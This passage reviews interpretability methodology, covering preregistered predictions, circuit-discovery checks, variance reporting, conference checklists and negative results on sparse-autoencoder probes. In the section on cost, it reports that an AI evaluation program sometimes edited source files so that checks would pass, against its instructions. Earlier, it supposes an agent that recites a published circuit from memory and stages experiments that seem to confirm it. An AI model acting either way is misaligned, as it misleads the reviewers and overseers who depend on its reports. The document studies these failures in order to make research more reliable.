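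The sceptic also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One success shows that a technique can help, while showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. Registration does not make that easier. But many interpretability claims are narrower. For example, a score of 50% on certain templates would refute the claim that 26 particular heads reproduce 80% of a behaviour on those templates.

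Two further objections are that researchers may become more determined to defend a prediction they have publicly committed to, and that some may register ideas just to claim them first. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that registries let researchers keep a plan private until the study is finished, which largely solves the second problem.

As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false positive would be harmful, such as research on medical or legal systems. By that standard, a study of modular addition would not need preregistration, but a study claiming that a company's model is safe because it lacks some mechanism for deception probably would.

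Hofman and colleagues tried out a two-step form with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students filled in the first part before training a model, stating the question, the data and the measure of success. They filled in the second part once the model was final but before seeing the test data. One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average, and kept to it even after deciding that the most common answer would be better.

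Five of the six students saw benefits in the form. When asked what they would do if the test results were disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which is the mistake the second part is meant to prevent. With so few students and only hypothetical questions, the study cannot show how much the form improves results, but it suggests that researchers can fill in a form without accepting the reason for it.

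Preregistration in two steps would suit circuit research. An analyst could first register the task and the faithfulness measure, explore freely on one set of prompts, and then register the exact circuit before testing it on another set.

The computer-vision conference ICCV hosted a preregistration workshop in 2019, and NeurIPS hosted similar ones in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues note that the NeurIPS workshops reviewed and accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments, so the workshops were offering registered reports. These are harder to organize than ordinary preregistration because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan. Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the workshops did not yet seem to have changed the field's practice.

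### A failed prediction that became the main finding

By 2026, some interpretability researchers were registering predictions without any reviewers. The most detailed record is in *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), which studies why small language models learn a rule and then lose it. For example, a model that has learned that "she" follows a girl's name prefers "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because". In one model trained on web text, accuracy on such sentences reached 94% by training step 925 and fell almost to zero by step 3,500, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. Models trained on simple stories, where the evidence is much more common, kept the rule.

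Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed and 12 failed. They could not score the other eight because a measurement or an edited text failed a registered validity check. For each of seven groups of predictions, they named a "falsifier", an outcome that would count against the group's central claim. Two of the seven falsifiers occurred.

Li and Sreedhar predicted that changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in the stories would destroy the rule, and that adding supporting sentences to the web text would restore it. Changing every such pronoun did destroy the rule in all three seeds, but the added sentences did not restore it in any seed, even at three times the density of supporting sentences in the stories.

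They then registered a follow-up to test whether the support had come too late. This time they added all of it before the point where the rule usually collapsed. Again, no seed recovered by the end of training, although one reached perfect accuracy while the extra sentences lasted.

This asymmetry became the paper's main finding. It is more credible because the authors had predicted the opposite, so it is hard to suspect them of steering the experiment towards it. They proposed their explanation, that the rules a model keeps are fixed early, after the results, and it still needs its own test. The failed recovery also involves only one rule in one very small type of model.

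The second falsifier concerned the model's internal preference for "she" over "he". The prediction assumed that every model trained on web text would end with accuracy below 50%, but one ended at 77%.

Overall, 65% of the scored predictions passed, but that figure is not very informative, because some predictions were much easier than others and many relied on the same training runs. Looking at which claims the failures affect is more useful. Li and Sreedhar theorized that a rule survives when the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for a competing pattern. Both of their predictions about how the ratio of the two would rank the rules failed. They later found that the program for counting evidence had recorded no girls' names in the web text, because of how the text was split into tokens.

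The paper's claim that one statistic predicts which rules survive is therefore less secure than its claim that reversing the evidence destroys a rule. A second experiment supports the claim about reversal. The researchers changed "an" to "a" before vowels at five increasing rates, and accuracy fell at every step, from 96% to zero. But two of the five predictions for this experiment failed, including one that the rule would survive when they changed half of the cases.

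A registered prediction also has to be clear enough to score. For the experiments that removed or restored evidence, Li and Sreedhar wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone, and checked that both programs agreed on artificial results before looking at the real ones. The labels can still be confusing. One table in the paper labels the three main web runs "unstable", meaning that accuracy was still changing at the end, while another counts all three as having lost the rule.

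### Pass marks that could not be missed

McCann set four numerical pass marks for an explanation of a small network that reads strings of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. An explanation had to match the network's outputs, its weights, the effects of patching its components, and the effects of disabling them. McCann applied the marks to the original network and to four retrained networks that shared its input and output weights.

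| What had to match | Pass mark | Original network | Four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Divergence below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Weights | Error below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of disabling | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The plan called for a hand-written program as the explanation, but McCann instead used the trained network itself, rearranged and labelled. The explanation's weights therefore matched the original network's perfectly by construction, so the original network could not have failed the three of the four tests that it seems to pass.

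The two correlations had a similar problem. McCann first predicted the effect of each component from the gradient at a single point. For patching, these predictions had correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects in five networks, far below the pass mark. The replacement method adds up the gradient along the whole path from the component's average value $m$ to its actual value $c$. For a single number, this gives

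$$\int_0^1 f'\big(m + t(c-m)\big)\,(c-m)\,dt = f(c) - f(m)$$

where $f$ is the network's loss. The right-hand side is the effect that the experiment measures, apart from its sign. The "prediction" and the measurement are therefore the same quantity, and the correlation falls short of 1 only because a computer has to approximate the integral. In terms of the earlier formula, $w$ and $\alpha$ are both 1.

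McCann acknowledges that these passes are trivial and that the output test, which the network missed by a factor of 1.74, was the only real one. The comparisons with retrained networks could have failed, and most of them did. Three of the four networks passed the output test, but none passed the others. The last two rows of the table also report the same measurement for these networks, so they count as only one test.

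These failures led McCann to propose that retrained networks differ by a rotation of their internal states. The evidence for that idea comes from later experiments, including those on the nine copies of Pythia-70m. The abstract describes the findings as validated "via a pre-registered four-bar operational framework". That overstates what the pass marks tested, because McCann proposed the rotation hypothesis to explain why networks had missed them.

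The paper also describes one "deviation" from the plan, a change in how training penalized large weights. The original penalty would have kept the output test out of reach. But the new explanation, the new method of prediction, and a tenfold cut in the number of test samples also departed from the plan. McCann reports all of these changes, but a single list would have made them much easier to find.

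### A registered grid and a later title

Jiang and Zhang registered a grid of 12,096 combinations of model, intervention, components, task and seed for their study of Mamba models. They ran half of them, because they had planned to leave two of the four tasks for later. They also registered several predictions about the "state sink", the tendency of some components to respond unusually strongly to tokens that mark a boundary, such as the start of a text.

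They expected at least three of four existing measures of the state sink to pick out roughly the same components as their own method, with a Jaccard index above 0.4. The index was between 0.07 and 0.15, above the chance level of about 0.05 but far below the prediction. They also expected two of the measures to be negatively correlated, which held clearly in two of seven models. A third prediction, that values of the signal controlling how strongly a token affects the model's memory would fall into two distinct groups, was met by a wide margin.

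Jiang and Zhang added the result that gives *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* its title while revising the paper. It compares two nearly separate sets of heads, and they label it a post-hoc analysis in an appendix. The effects are large, so a lucky sample of text is unlikely to explain them. The main concern is that the researchers were free to choose the second set of heads after seeing the earlier results. They point out that repeating the check on another model takes only two extra experiments, so a registered replication would take little work.

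The same paper shows a limit of registration. Jiang and Zhang fixed in advance the threshold at which a head counts as responding to a type of token. At that threshold, heads that respond to two types had 4.8 to 6.4 times the total effect of heads that respond only to the start of a text. At the strictest threshold they tried, the ratio in the smaller of the two models fell to almost 1. Because they registered the threshold, there is no reason to suspect that they picked it to get a large ratio, but the ratio still depends on it. Bell and Kampman make the general point that a preregistered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses.

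### Checking the dates

A reader who wants to know whether these plans really came first has to rely heavily on the authors.

| Paper | Where the plan is | What supports its date |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | In the authors' own code repository, released on GitHub | A sequence of dated entries |
| McCann | In an earlier "position piece" that is missing from the reference list | The author's word |
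| Jiang and Zhang | In a plan that went from version 0 to version 6; the appendix on preregistration names no registry | The authors' description of timestamped changes |

Li and Sreedhar provide the best evidence of the three. They kept their plan in Git, a system that records successive versions of files. Each entry has an identifier computed from its contents and from the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later identifier. But the dates come from their own computers, and someone could rebuild the whole history with false dates before publishing it. Readers can therefore verify only that the published history is consistent, although Li and Sreedhar write that readers can verify that each prediction came before its data.

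There is no sign that any of these authors invented a record, and an invented record would be unlikely to include 12 failed predictions. The weakness is also easy to fix. Hofman and colleagues suggest that committing the forms to a code repository could be a simple way to register a study, but they also note that registration works as long as a third party will time-stamp the document. A researcher can do both by keeping the plan in Git and depositing a copy with a registry.

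Li and Sreedhar also registered two predictions about 18 more networks, which they trained with new seeds and say they have never evaluated. The paper gives the identifier of the entry that contains these predictions, so they will be hard to change unnoticed now that the paper is public. Readers will still have to trust that nobody has evaluated the networks.

### Known circuits as targets

Some studies begin with an expected answer, because developers of circuit-discovery methods often test them on tasks with an already published circuit. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) reported that their new method, ACDC, selected 68 connections for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

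When the correct circuit is already known, a method can be checked against it, but its developers also know when to stop tuning. If they adjust the cut-off, the prompts or the replacement values until the published circuit appears, the match shows that some settings can recover it, but not that those settings would find the right circuit for a new task. Writing down the expected algorithm in advance doesn't help much either if the method of matching it to the network is flexible enough to fit any algorithm.

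The published circuit may also be wrong or incomplete. The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full logit difference, so a method that finds a real component outside it would have a correct finding scored as an error. If the new method and the original study both rely on patching, they may share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

The problem is likely to be worse when an AI agent does the analysis. The IOI paper has been public since 2022 and many later papers describe its circuit, so a recent language model was probably trained on text that contains the answer. An agent asked to explain how a model does the task could name head 9.9 from memory and then design experiments that seem to confirm it, and its report might look just like the report of a real discovery.

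Reordering the heads within each layer could reveal whether an agent is reciting the literature. The network would still compute the same thing, but the head that used to be 9.9 would have a different number, so an agent that still named 9.9 would be reciting. A task with no published circuit is a better test, because reordering would not catch an agent that remembers the algorithm and searches for heads that fit it. The developers could fix all the settings on known circuits, register them, and then run the method once on the new task with a pass mark for faithfulness on unseen prompts.

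### Exploration and secret trial runs

Many researchers object that they cannot predict anything useful until they have explored the data. van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. The same is true of much interpretability research. Few people would have predicted the seven groups of heads in the IOI circuit before looking at the network.

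Preregistration does not require researchers to predict what they will find. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would leave exploratory work unregistered and ask only that researchers label it as exploratory. Researchers who wanted to confirm a finding would then register a follow-up on new data. Researchers can also register a procedure instead of a predicted result. Bell and Kampman suggest this for choosing a model's training settings, where the plan could name the search method. A circuit study could likewise register the discovery method, the prompts and the cut-off without predicting any particular head.

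The sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues fears that a badge for registered work would push students towards safe, predictable hypotheses. This could happen if conferences rewarded registration by itself. The 2026 papers suggest that it doesn't have to happen, since failed predictions led to the most interesting parts of both *Natural Ungrokking* and *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

Researchers can also run an experiment in secret and register it afterwards, and this objection is harder to answer. In a clinical trial, the plan has to be in place before the first patient receives treatment, and many people would notice if it were not. An interpretability experiment has no starting point that outsiders would notice. Each of Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and all the runs together took roughly 36 hours of processor time. Anyone with similar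 equipment could finish the whole study in a few days, then register predictions they already knew were correct.

van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that no system can prevent this kind of fraud, and reply that greater transparency at least makes it harder. Registered reports offer some further protection, because reviewers may ask for changes that a secret trial run did not include. A plan could also take its seeds from a public number that does not exist yet, such as the result of a future lottery. That would stop researchers from choosing favourable seeds, although they could still find out in private what usually happens.

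The best protection is to predict something that nobody can test yet. For example, before a developer releases a new open model, a researcher could file a prediction in a public registry of which layers will contain the model's previous-word heads, along with the prompts and the pass mark. Outsiders could then check that the prediction predates the release and run the test themselves.

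## What papers report about variance and what conferences require

A reader who doubts a published circuit needs to know how much the result varied and what the researchers assumed when they concluded that the circuit causes the behaviour. Two audits in 2026 examined how often interpretability researchers report this. One checked papers for stated assumptions, and the other reran the code.

### Assumptions in ten papers, then thirty

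To conclude from patching that a circuit is how the model performs a task, a researcher has to assume that the circuit includes every route the model uses and that patching didn't activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions and checked whether papers state them.

One study selected ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, including the IOI paper and the ACDC paper, and one coder read and classified each. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None tested whether an assumption was false, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify it, and three more did so in part. The other two were written mainly to criticize such scores.

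A paper can address an assumption without giving it a section. For example, Wang and colleagues reported that other heads take over when the name-mover heads are disabled, which is evidence about parallel routes in the IOI task. The audit would also benefit from a second coder, since Lin and Liu describe the IOI study as patching 10 heads although its circuit has 26. They have published their evidence for each classification, so other researchers can check it.

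Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, this time from only the title, abstract, topic, venue and year. The coders recorded no section on assumptions in any of the 30. Abstracts rarely reveal which sections a paper has, so this result adds very little to the earlier count of zero.

Other counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu counted 19 of 30 papers as using a validation score in place of stated assumptions when they resolved coders' disagreements with the more lenient code, and 26 when they used the harsher one. The lenient count included all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that researchers who use patching have learned from published examples of misleading results.

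The coders agreed least about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognize. The low agreement could equally mean that the coders couldn't judge disclosure from abstracts.

The firmest result therefore comes from the ten papers whose main text the coder read. None had such a section, but even in a random sample of ten, that result would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one. These ten weren't a random sample, and Lin and Liu don't present the figure as an estimate for the whole field.

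### Rerunning the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 research outputs, each with its code. Ten were repositories that human researchers had published with their papers, and an AI agent produced the other 20. Ten of the agent's outputs were attempts to repeat known results, such as the IOI circuit, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.

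An evaluation program built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reran the experiments and filled in a checklist. Three of the paper's authors also applied the checklist by hand, one author per output. More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the plan, results and conclusions match.

The 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. The reproducibility part has up to 11 items, including whether the code repeats itself unnecessarily. The program evaluated each output three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any evaluation. Human-written repositories passed an average of 79% of items on the whole checklist. An output with a 79% chance of passing each of 11 independent items would fail at least one 93% of the time.

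Bai and colleagues report the 90% figure only for the whole mixture, but they separate some other results:

| | Human-written repositories | Agent's replications | Agent's open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of checks passed | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| Reported suitable error bars, intervals or significance tests | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average time for a human to evaluate one | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

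Of the 30 outputs, 24 failed the check on uncertainty, but the agent produced 20 of those. The 80% failure rate therefore reflects the agent's usual practice more than that of published research.

The human-written repositories also had problems. One project on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for training its probes and testing the method against attacks, although the paper reported both experiments. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook file that wouldn't open. All the generalization failures came from human-written repositories. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that works only with particular model designs.

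One of the agent's errors shows how an unreported choice of data can change a result. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's outputs and the model's. The evaluation program got 0.72 because it followed the written instructions and used all the examples, while the agent had used only the first 20 without mentioning it.

The human judges found 87 failures. The program found 67 of these and another 51 that the judges had missed. The judges later rated the program's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so they seem to have accepted most of its reasoning. But some of the 51 probably reflect different readings of the checklist. For example, the program and the judges agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The per-project averages in an appendix would add up to about 137 issues found only by the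 program, not 51, presumably because the appendix counts issues differently.

The sample is small and mixed, and the people who judged the program had helped write the paper about it. The paper's most useful result for peer review is probably that the program's agreement with the human judges fell from over 80% to about 45% on average when the program could read only the written report, or could read the code but not run it. Conference reviewers usually have little more than the written report to go on.

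### One seed, "roughly the same results", and unexplained intervals

Neither audit counted how many interpretability papers use several seeds. The closest figure is that six of the ten human-written repositories passed the check on uncertainty. Even if those ten were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. A paper could also pass by reporting intervals over prompts alone, so fewer than six may have measured seed variance.

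Biderman, Khan and colleagues write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that most circuit analysis covers one model, often at a single checkpoint. They give no count, but many well-known circuit papers fit the description. They also point out that researchers who compare seeds have to choose what to explain. Averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise, although those differences might reveal how training leads to one mechanism and not another.

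Some papers check other seeds but give no numbers. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether attention patterns reveal the steps a model takes to solve a problem. In one task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, and they trained a separate copy for each value of k. They used seed 42 for all training and analysis, and say in an appendix that they repeated the experiments with other seeds and got "roughly the same results".

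Hou and colleagues tried more than one seed, which is better than no check, but they don't report how many they tried or how much the scores varied. Their main score measures how well attention patterns reveal which numbers the model needs, compared with a random network. The score was 88.34 for k = 4 and 87.54 for k = 5, but without the spread across seeds, a reader can't tell whether that difference of 0.8 is meaningful. They had already done the runs, so they could have addressed this by adding a column with the lowest and highest scores.

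An interval can also mislead if the paper doesn't explain what varied. Suppose a circuit's average faithfulness is 87%, and the score varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 1,000 sentences, the 95% interval for the average is

$$87 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 87 \pm 1.2$$

Now suppose the researcher retrains the network with five seeds, finds a circuit in each, and gets the same average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between networks. With so few networks the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the interval becomes

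$$87 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{8}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 87 \pm 10$$

Both intervals are correct, but the narrow one describes only how precisely the researcher has measured one circuit in one network. A reader who mistakes it for the wide one will expect a retrained network to give almost the same score.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every submission in 2025 to include a completed checklist. Authors had to state on it whether they reported suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other appropriate information about statistical significance, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. Under the guidelines, they should explain what source of variation the error bars capture (such as the starting weights or the train-test split), how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

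Following these guidelines would resolve the ambiguity in the faithfulness example. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the checklist's instructions include the amount of computation required as an example. A study of a single trained model can therefore meet the requirement without estimating seed variance.

The question also applies only to numbers. Wang and colleagues could have satisfied it by reporting an interval for their 87%. But their main claim was that 26 particular heads carry out three steps, and an error bar can't be put on a list of heads. Authors can answer the question without checking whether the same heads reappear with new prompts, another replacement value or a retrained network.

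The checklist's question about limitations comes closer. Its guidelines encourage authors to state strong assumptions and consider how robust their results are if those assumptions fail. They also mention results that rest on only a few datasets or runs. An author could answer by stating the assumptions that Lin and Liu look for, but a general remark about small models and simple tasks would also be acceptable.

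Conferences could adapt the error-bar question to mechanisms by asking how often each component reappeared. A circuit paper might then report that one head appeared in 98 of 100 bootstrap samples and another in 41. The second head might still matter, but readers would know not to build on it without further evidence.

### Proposed reporting standards

Several groups have proposed standards specifically for interpretability.

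| Proposal | What researchers would provide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Whether the claim is causal, the assumptions behind it, and what happens if they fail | How much the result varies |
| Barez and colleagues | Scores for five properties, including stability across seeds and settings | A fixed standard for passing |
| van der Ben and colleagues | The choices behind automatic label scores, and at least one measure of stability | The model that scores the labels |
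| Lan and colleagues | A continuing public record of criticisms, replications and failed experiments | Any requirement for the original paper |

The calls for reform are not fully independent, because Fazl Barez co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues, the proposal by Lan and colleagues and the paper by Biderman and colleagues. In the survey, Barez and colleagues describe the proposal by Lan and colleagues as largely conceptual.

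**Stated assumptions.** Lin and Liu want conferences to add their requirements to existing checklists. Authors would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. The last option takes only a sentence, but it could help. A reader of an SAE paper would see that its conclusions depend on the SAE having found the model's own directions, and could then look for evidence across seeds.

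However, the requirements apply only to causal claims, and Lin and Liu accept that authors can avoid them by describing their findings in non-causal terms. Some authors might change only the wording, from "this head causes" to "this head is associated with". That would at least make the abstract more accurate, but many readers would probably still take the finding as causal.

**Agreement across seeds.** In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that researchers often underreport reproducibility and haven't yet treated it as something to improve. They propose running a method $K$ times with different seeds and averaging the similarity of the results over all pairs:

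$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\text{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of features or components found with seed $i$, and Align is a similarity measure such as the Jaccard index. The seed is that of the interpretability method, so the formula doesn't measure the effect of retraining the network.

An average can also hide the pattern of disagreement. Three runs have a mean Jaccard index of 0.5 if every pair scores 0.5, but also if two runs find identical circuits and the third scores only 0.25 with each of them. The second pattern might mean that the network has two alternative circuits, so authors should report the index for each pair as well.

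To measure sensitivity to settings, Barez and colleagues suggest dividing the gap between the highest and lowest results by the average. If three settings give faithfulness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Trying another setting can widen the gap but never narrow it, so results from three settings will tend to look more robust than results from thousands, the number Mahale tried. The score is only meaningful alongside the number and range of settings.

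The minimum checklist for label scores from van der Ben and colleagues is much narrower and easier to follow. Authors would name the text collection, explain how they chose the example passages, state how many random draws they made, give the name and version of the model that wrote the labels, and report at least one measure of stability. The list omits the SAE's training seed and the model that scores the labels. Van der Ben and colleagues held the scoring model fixed in their experiments but acknowledge that it can affect the results.

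One of their stability measures is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is close to 1 when some features consistently score higher than others, and close to 0 when a feature's score depends mostly on which passages the researcher drew. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend testing new draws of passages by default and requiring an ICC of at least 0.5. None of the four scoring methods they tested meets that threshold on either model, and the highest ICC is 0.35.

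Averaging several draws would help some methods. If one draw has an ICC of $r$, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$. A method with an ICC of 0.35 would pass with two draws, and one with an ICC of 0.18 would need five. Two of the four methods had ICCs at or below zero, and averaging a few more draws is unlikely to help them.

The other threshold is lenient. Van der Ben and colleagues require the top-scoring features from two draws to overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. With 250 features, two random lists of ten have an average Jaccard index of about 0.02. Two lists that share a single feature pass, with an index of 1/19, or about 0.05. Lists of ten would have to share nine features to clear the tentative bar of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggested for circuits.

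Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can comment on a finding at any time after publication. It would also hold results that rarely become papers, such as small corrections, failed replications and unfinished experiments, which are now scattered across social media, forums and private messages. Users could propose guidelines, debate them with links to evidence, and revise them. Software would track which claims depend on which assumptions and warn people following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

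A public record of later tests, linked to the original paper, would let newcomers see those tests before building on the result. No checklist at submission can do this. "Interpretability in the Wild", for example, couldn't have reported in 2022 what later researchers would find about its IOI circuit.

The platform needs active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't have yet. They hope to attract reviewers with public portfolios and credit for partial contributions. These incentives may not be enough, because checking someone else's experiment takes time and, as they note, currently does little for a researcher's career. They also cite standards from biology, medicine and software as precedents, but give no figures on whether those standards made results more reliable.

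### Cost and box-ticking

The compute needed to measure variance depends on the source of the variance. Redrawing prompts for a patching experiment takes little compute when the model is small, so a lack of compute is rarely a good reason to skip it. Retraining an SAE takes more, and most researchers can't retrain a large language model. A rule that every paper must report five seeds would be too weak for some studies and impossible for others. Conferences would do better to ask for the variation that bears on the claim, such as variation across SAE seeds for a paper about one SAE feature.

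Checking other people's work also takes a lot of time. The human judges needed 3.35 hours on average for each human-written repository. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, and checking each one once at that rate would take about 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work. The program that Bai and colleagues built took around an hour per human-written repository without occupying a reviewer. But in early runs it sometimes edited the source files so that a check would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tightened its instructions, but still saw some unwanted code changes. A conference could use such a program to find problems for a person to confirm, but a pass from the program alone would be weak evidence.

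The other common objection, which the people proposing standards take seriously, is that researchers will treat a standard as a box to tick. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to be only one part of an assessment. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate. van der Ben and colleagues call passing their thresholds a minimum condition, not a guarantee that the scores are valid. None of these papers tests whether adopting its standard would make findings more reproducible.

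The wording of a requirement probably affects how easily authors can meet it without doing anything useful. They can answer "Did you try other seeds?" with "yes, with similar results". A request for a list of the components or features found in each run is harder to answer vaguely, and it adds almost no work once the runs are finished. Readers could then calculate their preferred overlap score, see which components recur, and apply their own threshold.

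## Published negative results and replications

Reporting standards apply only to experiments that researchers write up. If researchers publish a method's successes but not its failures, the literature will mislead readers even when every paper in it is accurate.

Suppose that probes trained on SAE features and probes trained on a model's raw internal state are equally accurate, and 100 teams each compare the two on a different dataset. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About five teams will measure an advantage of more than 3.3 points for the SAE probe, enough to pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level. If only those teams publish, readers will find five papers reporting an average advantage of 4.1 points, although the true difference is zero. If a tenth of the other teams also publish, the average across all the papers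 is still about 1.3 points.

Unpublished experiments leave few traces, so it is hard to say how strong this bias is in interpretability. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs failed to help with a practical task. Other failures may have gone unpublished, or few people may have made the comparison. Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the best-known negative result about SAEs as informal notes in March 2025, because the team did not think the material would make a good paper.

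### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the notes, had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether that work was proving useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE with, so they chose a task that mattered in itself, detecting when a user's prompt has a harmful purpose.

They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Dense probes read the whole internal state, while sparse probes read only one or a few SAE features. They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

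The training data had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests of kinds absent from the training data.

Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Sparse probes with more features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. (The notes are inconsistent about how many features this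 took. The summary gives about 20, while the results section says that five closed most of the gap.)

The problem was partly that the SAE had lost relevant information. On familiar prompts, ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the internal state had an AUC only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the real state, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower.

The comparison somewhat favored the dense probe. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAEs could at best tie with it. It also benefited from the SAEs. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them too.

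Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they did not call SAEs useless. They wrote that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They were also influenced by other teams' failures with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and by how rarely anyone had shown SAEs beating a good baseline.

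### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, on 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page.

With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, one of them will probably beat the ordinary methods on any given test set by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on a validation set for each task, then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the test score.

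With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve the average score when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

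One of the eight concerned whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, although its label mentioned only living rooms and not a language.

These results conflicted with an earlier Anthropic report by Bricken and colleagues (2024), which found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That report used one dataset and took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole-prompt method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token, and when they could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These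 percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper describes a sample of 60, so the exact rates are uncertain.

According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, SAEs repeatedly looked promising during the project until the researchers found a stronger baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines, which makes it less likely that they put too little effort into them.

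### Whether probing was a fair test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the DeepMind notes that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. Even if an SAE split the internal state into exactly the concepts the model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them would generalize better only if "harmful intent", as the people who built the datasets understood it, depended on just a few of those concepts. Marks saw no strong reason to expect that. He would have preferred a test in which a person reads the features' labels and excludes the irrelevant ones, because that would use the SAE's main advantage.

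Smith and colleagues had similar doubts by the time they wrote up the results. They list several possible explanations, including that harmful intent is too vague to be a single concept and that the SAE missed the right directions. DeepMind's Neel Nanda replied to Marks that the failure counts against SAEs either way, because a useful tool should help with tasks people care about.

Both arguments seem right. The probing results are good evidence against using SAE features as detectors when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence that the features misrepresent the model.

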